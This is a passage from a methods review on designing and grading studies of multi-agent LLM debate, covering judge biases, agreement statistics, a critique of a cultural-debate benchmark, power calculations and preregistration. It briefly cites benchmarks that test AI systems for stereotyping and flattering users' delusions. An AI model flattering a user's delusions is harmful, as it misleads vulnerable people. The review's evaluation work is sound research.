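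Even with a decent judge, the sample has to be large. Suppose that in each arm of the invented example, the judge grades 1,000 answers and people grade another 200. If the two arms are independent, the 95% margin on the difference between them is about 13 points with the Rogan–Gladen formula and 8 with PPI++. Using only the human grades gives a margin of 10, so the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than having no judge. All three margins are too wide to establish a five-point gain.

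These methods also treat the human grade as the truth, and Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. When people split 60–40 on a dilemma, the evaluator has to decide what the human grade means before correcting anything. One option is to count an answer as good if most graders from a named population accept it.

### Length, formatting and hedging

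Judges differ in whether they reward length. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. It also gives the same difference for answers with and without markdown formatting, such as bold text and bullet points.

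| Judge | Longer minus shorter | Formatted minus plain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Formatting is probably the more neglected problem. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose the formatted version an average of 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

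In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. But they used ordinary chatbot answers, which differ in much more than length, so a judge could still reward padding when the answers differ in little else. Soumik's pairs are more relevant to a debate study.

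Length can mislead judges on cultural material too. *CURE*, a 2025 test of cultural reasoning, reports a human audit of 400 answers in which the judge and the annotators disagreed strongly on 78. In about 19 of those (24%), the judge had mistaken length for logical consistency.

Hedging doesn't reliably raise an answer's score from a model judge. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes a test on job interview answers in which Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 1 to a sensible reply about taking feedback constructively, apparently because it began with "I try to". If debate made the agents appropriately less certain, scores from a judge like that would hide the improvement.

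### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also favour answers from its own family of models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge one another's answers to 194 prompts. Within its own family, a judge graded only answers from a model of a different size, never its own.

To test whether judges favor their own family's answers, Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and compared the judges. Each family's answers got more support from their own family's judge than from the other three, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. Controlling for quality with human preferences hardly changed the effect. Simply checking whether each judge supports its own family's answers more than other families' answers is misleading. It makes Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi not at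 all, but only because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

Familiarity seems to explain a good part of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. Such text was more predictable to the judges, and accounting for this cut the estimated preference by 61%. This makes the bias hard to remove by concealing the models' names. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports that doing so removed only about 8% of the judges' preference for their own answers.

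Not every judge favors its own answers. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, while Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores.

If the same model writes the answers in both arms, much of this bias should cancel out. It matters more when different models debate each other and the baseline is a single model, because the judge may be related to the model that wrote one final answer but not to the model that wrote the other.

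### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often defend a judge by reporting the percentage of answers on which it agrees with people. That percentage can be high even if the judge has no skill. Suppose a person and a judge grade the same 100 answers. The person accepts 80 and the judge accepts 90. They both accept 75 and both reject 5, so they agree on 80%.

If they had graded at random while accepting the same numbers, both would have accepted 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and both would have rejected 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. Chance alone would therefore produce 74% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two graders cover:

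$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} = 0.23,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would also agree with the person 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. If both graders accepted half the answers, 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

Norman and colleagues report 85% agreement but a kappa of only about 0.48 on a common benchmark of chatbot answers. Some of that gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out.

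Model judges do fairly well on cultural and ethical material when the question is narrow and someone has written down the standard:

- *The Culture Within* (2026) reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.73 for two judges that checked whether answers followed a documented norm.
- *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for specific kinds of undesirable AI behaviour, reports 0.71 between its judge and people, and 0.76 between people.
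- *CURE* reports 0.79 for whether a cultural answer was correct, and 0.82 between people.

Expert rubrics for moral reasoning divide the grading into narrow questions of this sort, which should help for the same reason.

Language-model judges do much worse when they have to supply the cultural knowledge or sense the tone. *InsideOut* (2025) tested seven judges on whether an interview script treats the interviewee's culture as foreign. Their kappas with two human experts ranged from −0.16 (worse than chance) to 0.53. The experts' kappa with each other was only about 0.60.

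*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) shows how percent agreement can mislead. On two of its four criteria, a Gemini 2.0 Flash judge and a human annotator gave the same score about 60% of the time, but their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only about 0.1. The human's average score was 0.05 on both criteria, so nearly all the human grades must have been zero, and a judge that always gave zero would have matched them more often than Gemini did. Gemini's average was above 0.5.

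Language model judges can be too strict as well as too generous, so an evaluator can't assume which way their errors go. In *The Culture Within*, people accepted 59% of the answers, while the judges accepted about 49%.

### Which people the judge agrees with

A model judge can have a good overall kappa and still fail for some communities. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people from five African communities to score illustrated AI-written stories about their own communities from 0 to 100. Five model judges scored the same stories. For the Luo stories, the judges' scores correlated strongly with people's (0.82 to 0.89). For the AmaXhosa stories, no judge's scores correlated significantly with people's. For the Xichangana stories, the judges scored 35 to 45 points too high.

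If a judge overscored both arms by 40 points, the error would cancel in the difference between their scores. But scores that high leave little room for a gain to show.

People from different countries may also apply different standards. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked five people in each of 12 countries whether an AI system in a short scenario had shown behaviour such as stereotyping or flattering a user's delusions. The majority answer was the same in every country for only one of 11 questions, and four questions produced opposite answers. Some of this is surely noise, since one person can change a majority of five, and the researchers adapted the scenarios to each country. Still, as *Jury Duty* (2026) also objects, saying that a model agrees with human annotators doesn't specify whose judgements it matches.

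### Five personas and a "no bias" score

Tan and colleagues' study combines most of these difficulties. Their method, Multi-Agent Cultural Debate, gives each of five agents a cultural persona: an urban planner in Amsterdam, a student from Guangzhou, a health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each agent first answers from its own culture's perspective, then reads the others' answers and revises its own. For the revision, it is instructed to find common ground by "seeking a general answer to the question". A separate summary model merges the results.

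The questions come from their benchmark, CEBiasBench, which covers food, festivals, etiquette, daily habits and customs. A judge labels each answer as Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern, otherwise biased, or not biased. The score is the share of answers labelled "no bias". These are the scores on the English questions when GPT-4o wrote the answers:

| Judge | Direct answer | Cultural debate | Change |
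|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 93.9% | +33.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.0% | 77.0% | +26.0 |
| GPT-5 | 73.0% | 88.0% | +15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0% | 54.0% | +13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.0% | 11.0% | +1.0 |
| Mistral Large | 17.0% | 17.0% | 0.0 |
| GLM4 9B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 21.0% | −9.0 |
| Average | 47.6% | 57.6% | +10.0 |

The judges' scores for the same direct answers ranged from 10% to 99%. GLM4 called nearly everything unbiased and Llama called nearly everything Western, so neither could have detected much of a gain. The other judges disagree about the size of the change and, in one case, its direction. The average of +10 doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it depends on which judges are in the panel. People checked the benchmark's questions but didn't grade the answers, so nobody knows which judge is closest to human opinion.

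Length bias and family preference, two common biases in model judges, don't seem to explain the gain here. The debated answers were short, and the GPT-4o judge also raised scores for models outside its own family, by 37.6 points for Mistral Large and 24 for Qwen3-8B.

The instruction to seek a general answer is a more likely cause. In a test with Qwen3-32B as judge, the full method scored 80%, but only 61% without that instruction. The same judge gave 63% to a direct answer from Qwen3-8B, apparently the model used in that test. Conversation among five cultural personas therefore didn't improve the score unless the agents were also told to seek a general answer. The instruction alone wasn't enough either, since five agents without personas scored 59%. An ordinary debate in the style of Du and colleagues lowered GPT-4o's average from 47.6% to 39.5%.

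The missing baseline is a single model, without a persona, that is given the judge's definition of "no bias" and told to satisfy it. If that model also scored about 80%, the debate would be using extra compute just to pass on the grading criteria.

### When debaters and judges share a goal

Because single judges disagreed so much, Tan and colleagues also used a panel called Multi-Agent Vote. Its judges have cultural personas, like the debaters, and the panel uses their most common label. By this measure, cultural debate raised GPT-4o's score from 69% to 86%.

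The set-up is circular because GPT-4o played both the debaters and the judges, and both roles had the same goal. The debaters looked for an answer that five cultural personas could share, and the judges, also in cultural personas, checked whether it leaned towards any one culture. These judges are likely to approve of the compromise even if people in Nairobi or Amman would not. The paper prints the debaters' personas but not the judges', so the two sets may overlap only partly. The personas may also matter less than the shared model and goal, because the measured gain was even larger when GPT-4o judged without a persona.

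The panel's tie-break also favours "no bias". Suppose each of five judges independently has a 40% chance of choosing "no bias", a 40% chance of "Western" and a 20% chance of "East Asian". The panel would return "no bias" 55% of the time and "Western" only 39%. The rule applies to both arms, but it helps debate more if debated answers split the judges more often, which is plausible for answers that combine several cultures' customs. Publishing the vote counts would show how often the judges split.

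### Is a neutral answer a better one?

When asked about breakfast, GPT-4o first answered that people usually eat eggs, toast or cereal, and the GPT-4o judge labelled this answer Western. After the cultural debate, the answer was "a staple carbohydrate with a flavorful side" and a warm drink.

The first answer wrongly treats one region's habits as everyone's. The second avoids that mistake by saying almost nothing. It would be little use to someone planning breakfast for guests from Jordan, and it leaves out everything the agent from Amman could have contributed. Some other debated answers are better, and mention dishes such as mansaf and ugali that the direct answers omitted. The "no bias" label doesn't distinguish an answer that includes several cultures from one that includes none.

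Tan and colleagues argue that the short answers are efficient because they have more distinct content words per 100 characters (8.65, compared with 8.11 for direct answers). But a vague answer can also score well on this measure, since "staple", "carbohydrate", "flavorful" and "side" all count as distinct content words.

Neutrality also suits some questions better than others. An agent could say, without bias, that Michael should follow local custom about his plate, yet not know what the Egyptian custom is. Tan and colleagues say that neutrality isn't best for every task. A fairer test would have graders from each population judge separately whether the response favours another culture and whether it is accurate and useful for their own.

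### Letting the judges debate

If single judges are unreliable, they might correct one another. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had several copies of a model grade an item, read one another's reasoning and grade it again. They prove that this beats a majority vote on the first grades, but the proof assumes that at least one judge starts with correct reasoning and that the judges' responses are independent given the correct interpretation of the task. The second assumption will often be false when the judges are copies of one model and read one another's messages.

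Debate between model judges can raise or lower their accuracy. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing, debate between Gemini 2.0 Flash judges raised accuracy from 77.8% to 81.8%. On the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench, debate between Llama 3.1 8B judges lowered it from 81.8% to 74.0%.

All these tasks have answer keys, so the researchers could tell when the judges had improved. On an open-ended cultural question, judges might debate and agree without being right, and it would be as hard to tell as it is with the debaters they were grading. Soumik also cites work by Ma and colleagues (2025) in which adding perspectives amplified some judging biases.

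### How to set up the grading

The judges should come from model families that neither the debate nor the baseline uses. Several judges are better than one, but the choice of judges still matters. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's members changed 18.5% of the outcomes. When judges compare two answers side by side, they should see each pair in both orders, because swapping the order reversed 55.4% of the verdicts in the same study.

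The judge shouldn't know which answer came from a debate. Removing the label isn't enough if the text reveals the source. For example, Tan and colleagues' prompt told agents to end with a summary of what they had in common with other cultures, which could identify the debate answer. The evaluator should also remove formatting from both answers and set the same length limit for both before either is written. Cutting long answers afterwards would be unfair because it removes content, and Soumik's judges rightly preferred a complete answer to a truncated one at least 88% of the time.

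Human graders should come from the populations that the answers are about, and shouldn't know which experimental arm produced an answer. Asking for a reason with each grade helps, because a model judge and a person may reject the same advice on different grounds. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) collects grades and reasons from both people and models to find such differences, and treats the majority's verdict as a point of comparison, not as moral truth.

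The results should give each judge's score for each arm, its kappa with each group of graders, and the shares of good and bad answers it accepted in each arm. If the judges disagree about whether debate helped, as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did, evaluators have to rely on the human-graded answers. If there are too few of those, the direction of the effect is unknown, even if the average effect across judges is positive.

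## How would one study test debate on all three kinds of task?

A single study can hold the design of the debate constant and change only the kind of question. Separate papers probably differ in their models, prompts and number of agents too. So if one paper finds that debate helps on exam questions and another finds that it loses facts in moral dilemmas, those results don't show that debate suits facts better than ethics. Motger and colleagues count about a dozen interacting design decisions in any debate, and warn that comparisons across studies are unreliable when papers don't state those decisions.

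### The same debate for every question

Five copies of one model answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons once, and answer again. The group's answer is the most common final answer, with ties broken at random. A model with open weights is preferable because the team can keep using the same version throughout the study. A pilot should confirm that the model has room to improve on all three tasks. The team can then repeat the study with a model from another family and analyse those results separately.

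All the arms (experimental conditions) continue from the same saved first answers, generated with a single prompt, because Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that announcing a debate can itself change verdicts. One exchange is enough to begin with, since the arms would start a second one from different answers.

Every question has five options, and agents can give their reasons in up to 150 words. The ethical questions use the forum's five verdicts. On the cultural questions, agents estimate what share of a country's people gave a particular answer to a survey, choosing from the ranges 0–20%, 20–40% and so on. The total variation distance here is the difference between the middle of the range they vote for and the survey result. In the survey question described earlier, 83% of Russians chose a strong economy over a good democracy, so the distance is 13 points if the agents vote for 60–80% and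 7 points if they vote for 80–100%.

| | Factual | Ethical | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,600 from MMLU-Pro, cut to five options | 710 disputed stories from *Scruples* | 60 World Values Survey questions in each of 40 countries |
| Standard | Answer key | List of critical facts | Survey results |
| Primary measure | Accuracy of the vote | Share of critical facts that an agent names | Distance between the voted range and the survey |
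| Best score | 100% | What careful people achieve | About 5 points, because the ranges are 20 points wide |

After each agent gives its last answer on the ethical task, the software privately asks it to name up to eight facts that bear on its verdict. The score is the average over the five agents. Wan and colleagues have already divided these 710 stories into facts and marked the critical ones. Their annotators' average match with the labels was only 0.767, so people should review the lists before the study starts.

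Agents can't raise their expected score on this measure just by converging. If each agent replaced its list with a copy of a randomly chosen peer's, the lists would become more alike, but the expected share of critical facts would stay the same. An agent can raise the score only by adding facts it had missed or by switching to a better list. The measure doesn't capture how well an agent weighs the facts, but it is compatible with all three views of ethics described earlier.

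### What each arm is for

| Arm | What follows the first answers | What a comparison with debate measures |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | Nothing; the software takes a vote | The effect of everything after the first answers |
| Reconsider alone | Each agent reconsiders without seeing its peers | The effect of the exchange (primary comparison) |
| Reconsider alone, repeated | The same again, in fresh calls | Chance differences, when compared with the row above |
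| Answers only | Agents see their peers' answers | The effect of adding reasons |
| Debate | Agents see answers and reasons | |
| Placebo | Agents see answers with irrelevant text in place of the reasons | The effect of what the reasons say, apart from their length |
| Budget-matched baseline | More independent samples, about 20 in total | Whether the tokens would do more good elsewhere |

The figure of 20 samples comes from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, assuming that prompts and answers are equally long. The actual number should come from each task's token logs.

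The answers to the ethical questions are lists of facts, which a vote can't combine, so the budget-matched baseline needs a different last step there. In one further call, the model reads all the independent samples and writes a single list. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends this kind of comparison for open-ended answers. If debate only helps agents collect facts already scattered among their first answers, the extra call may do that just as well.

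The cultural task also needs a baseline that uses no model, the average survey result across all the other countries. One run of the whole study takes about 280,000 model calls.

### Three results that do not average

Suppose debate raises accuracy by 2 points on the factual questions and lowers the distance by 2 points on the cultural ones. Both are improvements, but adding the two changes gives zero. Reversing the sign of the distance fixes that, but a point still means something different on each measure. A point of accuracy is one more question in a hundred that the group gets right, while a point of distance is a small shift in an estimate, and many such shifts can occur without correcting a single wrong answer.

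The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose accuracy rises by 2 points, while the distance on every cultural question worsens from 0.20 to 0.23, or 3 points. The average effect is then (2 − 3)/2, or −0.5. Many researchers prefer squared distance, which penalises large errors more. Squared distance worsens from 0.040 to 0.053, or 1.3 points, so the average effect becomes +0.35. Debate therefore looks harmful with the first measure and helpful with the second, even though the agents' answers are the same.

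It's better to give each task its own result, starting with the sign of debate minus reconsidering alone. To compare sizes, the team can divide each gain by the headroom that was left without the exchange:

$$\text{scaled gain} = \frac{\text{debate} - \text{control}}{\text{best score} - \text{control}}.$$

For distance, both the top and the bottom of the fraction are negative when debate helps, so an improvement still comes out positive. Here are some invented results:

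| Measure | Reconsider alone | Debate | Best score | Scaled gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 78% | 100% | 8% |
| Critical facts named | 60% | 63% | 85% | 12% |
| Distance | 20 points | 18 points | 5 points | 13% |

This scaling assumes the team knows the best possible score. The 85% for critical facts would be only an estimate, based on people who read the stories but didn't help write the lists. If it were 75%, the scaled gain would be 20% instead of 12%. A model might also score higher than those people, in which case 85% isn't a ceiling.

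Another assumption is that closing a tenth of the gap is equally hard wherever the gap starts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that gains shrink near the ceiling and suggests comparing log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is accuracy. Log odds don't require an estimate of the headroom, but they work only for proportions, not for the distance measure.

The formula can also exaggerate losses. If accuracy falls from 96% to 94%, it gives −50%, although the group has lost only about one in fifty of its right answers. The study should therefore always report the unscaled figures alongside the scaled ones.

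### One scenario, three questions

Even when all the tasks use the same debate setup and five answer options, they differ in topic, text length and who supplied the standard for judging answers. A gain on exam questions but not on forum stories could simply mean that agents handle short prompts better. Matched sets, in which all three kinds of question are about the same scenario, reduce this problem.

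The Disneyland dilemma could become a matched set if we added a few invented details, such as that the couple save £750 a month towards a house and the trip costs £4,500.

- Factual: by how many months would the trip delay the purchase? (Six.)
- Ethical: who, if anyone, is in the wrong?
- Cultural: what share of adults in Egypt would say that he should pay for the trip?

The text and the number of options are now the same. Extra steps, such as interest on the savings, could make the calculation hard enough for some agents to get it wrong.

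Matching scenarios doesn't equalise how much people agree, however. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people labelled the same 100 dilemmas. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.92 on what was best for the person described, but 0.32 and 0.36 in two sets of judgements about which decision was right. The study therefore has to set the best achievable score for each question from people's answers to that question, even when the scenario is the same.

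New scenarios also need new survey data, which is expensive. With 150 scenarios, two countries and 100 people per scenario in each country, the team needs 30,000 judgements, or 1,000 people judging 30 scenarios each. With 150 factual questions, the study can reliably detect only gains of about 7 points or more if debate changes the correctness of 10% of the answers. The matched sets are therefore best used as a check on the main results, mostly on the direction of the effect.

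### How many questions

Each factual question gets an answer in both arms, so the comparison should be between the two answers to the same question. Call the difference +1 if only debate was right, −1 if only the control was right, and 0 otherwise. If $d$ is the share of questions where the difference isn't zero and $\delta$ is the true gain, the variance of these differences is $d - \delta^2$. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a general formula for the number of questions, which here becomes

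$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of .05, and the 0.84 to 80% power. A study of this size would therefore detect a true gain of $\delta$ four times out of five. If debate raises accuracy by 2 points and changes the correctness of 10% of answers, then $\delta = 0.02$, $d = 0.10$ and $N$ is about 1,950. On average, debate would correct 117 wrong answers and make 78 correct answers wrong.

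| True gain | 4.4% of answers change correctness | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,420 | 7,840 | 15,690 |
| 2 points | 850 | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 4 points | 210 | 480 | 970 |

The first column uses the rate measured in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, where 214 of 4,900 majority answers differed in correctness between debate and reconsidering alone. Those agents ran at temperature 0, which limits random variation, so a team using a higher temperature should expect a higher rate and measure it in a pilot.

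Ignoring the pairing would require far more questions, about 6,950 in each arm to compare 76% with 78%. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

Common calculators can also lead to a number of questions that is too small. Comparing 65% with 60% requires 1,028 questions when the correlation between the two models' results is 0.30. A user who multiplies the output of G*Power or R's pwr package by one minus the correlation gets 515. The calculators' output is correct for two separate groups, but this adjustment doesn't convert it properly.

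For the ethical task, the differences are measured as shares of facts, so their standard deviation has to be estimated from the pilot. If it is 20 percentage points, 710 stories are enough to detect a gain of about 2 percentage points.

### Questions and countries as clusters

Treating five agents' answers to one question, or two runs of the same question, as independent evidence would be a mistake. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) for the figure that standard errors can more than triple once the analysis allows for repeated samples. Miller's paper also recommends analyzing the differences between paired answers. The problem seems to be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluations understate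 standard errors by 40% to 60%.

A bootstrap deals with this by resampling whole questions. The software draws 2,600 questions at random from the original 2,600, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each question together. It recalculates the gain, repeats the process several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For a scaled gain, it should also recalculate the headroom each time. On matched sets, it should draw whole scenarios with all three of their questions.

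The cultural task needs resampling by country as well as by question, because a model that misjudges one Egyptian attitude may misjudge others. Suppose the gains on any two questions about the same country have a correlation of 0.05. By the same formula as for correlated agents, 60 questions in each of 40 countries are worth about 600 independent questions. The same total of 2,400, split into 160 questions in each of 15 countries, is worth only about 270, so adding countries helps more than adding questions per country. These figures leave out the correlation between countries on the same question, so the real ones will be lower.

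Keshmirian and colleagues handled a similar problem with a regression that gave each dilemma its own baseline. This would also work for the ethical task, provided the team chooses between the two methods before seeing the data.

### Three tests and a null result

Each primary measure gets one test, so the study has three chances of a false positive. Holm's method corrects for this. It compares the smallest of the three p-values with .05/3, the next with .05/2 and the last with .05, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. To keep 80% power at the strictest threshold, the factual task needs about 2,600 questions instead of 1,950. All other comparisons are secondary, and the paper should label them that way.

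The repeated arm shows how much the results of two identical procedures can differ. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks under set-ups that should have behaved alike because their coordination features were inactive. Two of the set-ups differed by 10 points in one run and by 0 in the next. Another pair differed by 18 points, which was significant even after correction, and then by −3. Seven of the ten recent multi-agent systems they examined had reported gains smaller than that range. Long conversations with a simulated customer are probably noisier than exam questions, and 100 tasks is a small test, so the numbers won't carry over. But a second run is still the easiest way to avoid mistaking a large chance difference for a real one.

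A non-significant result doesn't show that debate has no effect. To rule out a meaningful effect, the team should choose in advance the smallest change it cares about, say 2 points, and check whether the confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. With 2,600 questions and 10% of answers changing correctness, an estimate of +0.3 has a 90% interval from −0.7 to +1.3, so any effect is probably too small to matter.

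The study should also include a few questions where the outcome of the debate is already known. For example, the software could show an agent with a wrong answer three peers who have the right one. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, this usually led GPT-4o to correct itself. If none of the team's agents change their answers, they may not be receiving the messages.

### Fixing the plan before the data

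Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, measures and analysis plan before collecting the results. With seven arms, three tasks and several ways to score each, some comparison will almost certainly favour debate by chance, and a team that sees the results before choosing its main comparison can easily persuade itself that this one was the most important. The plan should include the prompts, the three primary measures, the smallest gain of interest, the treatment of blank answers and refusals, and the rule for dropping faulty questions.

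Study plans usually change along the way. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether language models act on their own moral judgement, handled this well. The researchers recorded their plan before generating any scenarios and logged every later decision as a dated amendment, seventeen in all. When they changed something after seeing data, they reported the verdict under both the old choice and the new one.

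Sajjadi Mohammadabadi stored his plan with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, but didn't register it publicly. A hash is convincing only if someone outside the team had it before the results came in. Registering the plan publicly solves this problem and is free.

### Three patterns of results

The table shows invented results, in points, for debate minus reconsidering alone. Positive numbers are improvements, except in the first column. Each effect on a primary measure has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points.

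| Agreement | Accuracy | Critical facts | Closeness to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| +25 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| +25 | +2.8 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| +25 | +0.3 | +4.0 | −2.5 |

In the first row, debate made the agents agree but had almost no other effect. The margins are narrow enough to rule out a 2-point gain on any of the three tasks. If the estimates were the same but the margins were 5 points, the study would be too small to rule out that gain.

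The second row could mean that arguing helps when a question has a correct answer, but the factual task may also have had clearer labels or shorter texts. The first explanation is more likely if debate improves the answers to the sums in the matched sets but not to the ethical questions about the same scenarios. The other arms could still undermine it. If the answers-only arm also gained 2.8 points, the agents' reasons added nothing measurable. If the budget-matched vote gained 4, the team should draw more samples instead of running a debate.

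In the last row, the agents named more of the relevant facts but became worse at estimating what people in a given country think. The average of the three effects, +0.6, would hide both changes. Perhaps the agents convinced one another with arguments that few people in those countries accept. The team could check whether the estimates moved towards the model's own opinion or towards the global average. Either way, debate would be a reasonable way to give advice but a poor way to predict survey results.

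### What to report

The PACE checklist has seven items, and most of them concern computation. A study across three tasks needs all seven, with some additions:

| PACE item | Addition for three tasks |
|---|---|
| Which baseline the debate faced, and what the team matched | The result against reconsidering alone, for each task |
| All six resources for both systems, including which ones nobody measured | The cost of model judges and human graders |
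| The tokens of every call, including reused ones | Blank answers and refusals in each arm |
| Whether the baseline got more or less of each declared resource | Separate ratios for each task, since stories are longer than exam questions |
| The gap between debate and sampling at equal cost, with its interval | Scaled and unscaled gains, with the best score assumed |
| Evidence each agent had, tools, mix of models, random seeds and logs | Full prompts, and each agent's first and last answers |
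| Computation spent on finding the design, including failed attempts | The registered plan and its amendments |

Because PACE is mainly about accuracy and cost, its list omits some things that matter for ethical and cultural questions. The paper should also describe who supplied the labels and how much those people agreed with each other. It should report the agreement between agents, the numbers of corrective and harmful changes, any model judge's error rates in each arm, and the cultural results by country.

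### A cheaper version

A small team can use three agents and only three conditions: first answers, reconsidering alone and debate. The team can also compare debate with a vote on its first answers, which needs no extra calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls this comparison PACE-Minimum. With 850 exam questions, 200 stories and 20 survey questions in each of 20 countries, the study takes about 15,000 calls, roughly a twentieth of the full design. The evalci library can handle the paired comparisons, the clustering and the correction for multiple tests.

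On the exam questions, the team can save more by running the second round only where the first answers differ. They differed on 21% of questions in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. The undisputed questions still count in the final score, and a small sample of them should also go through the debate, in case it changes answers that all the agents shared.

This version can detect a gain of about 3 points in accuracy, or 4 in critical facts, under the same assumptions as before and without the correction for multiple tests. It has no budget-matched baseline, so it can't show that debate beats one, but it can show on which tasks the other arms are worth running.
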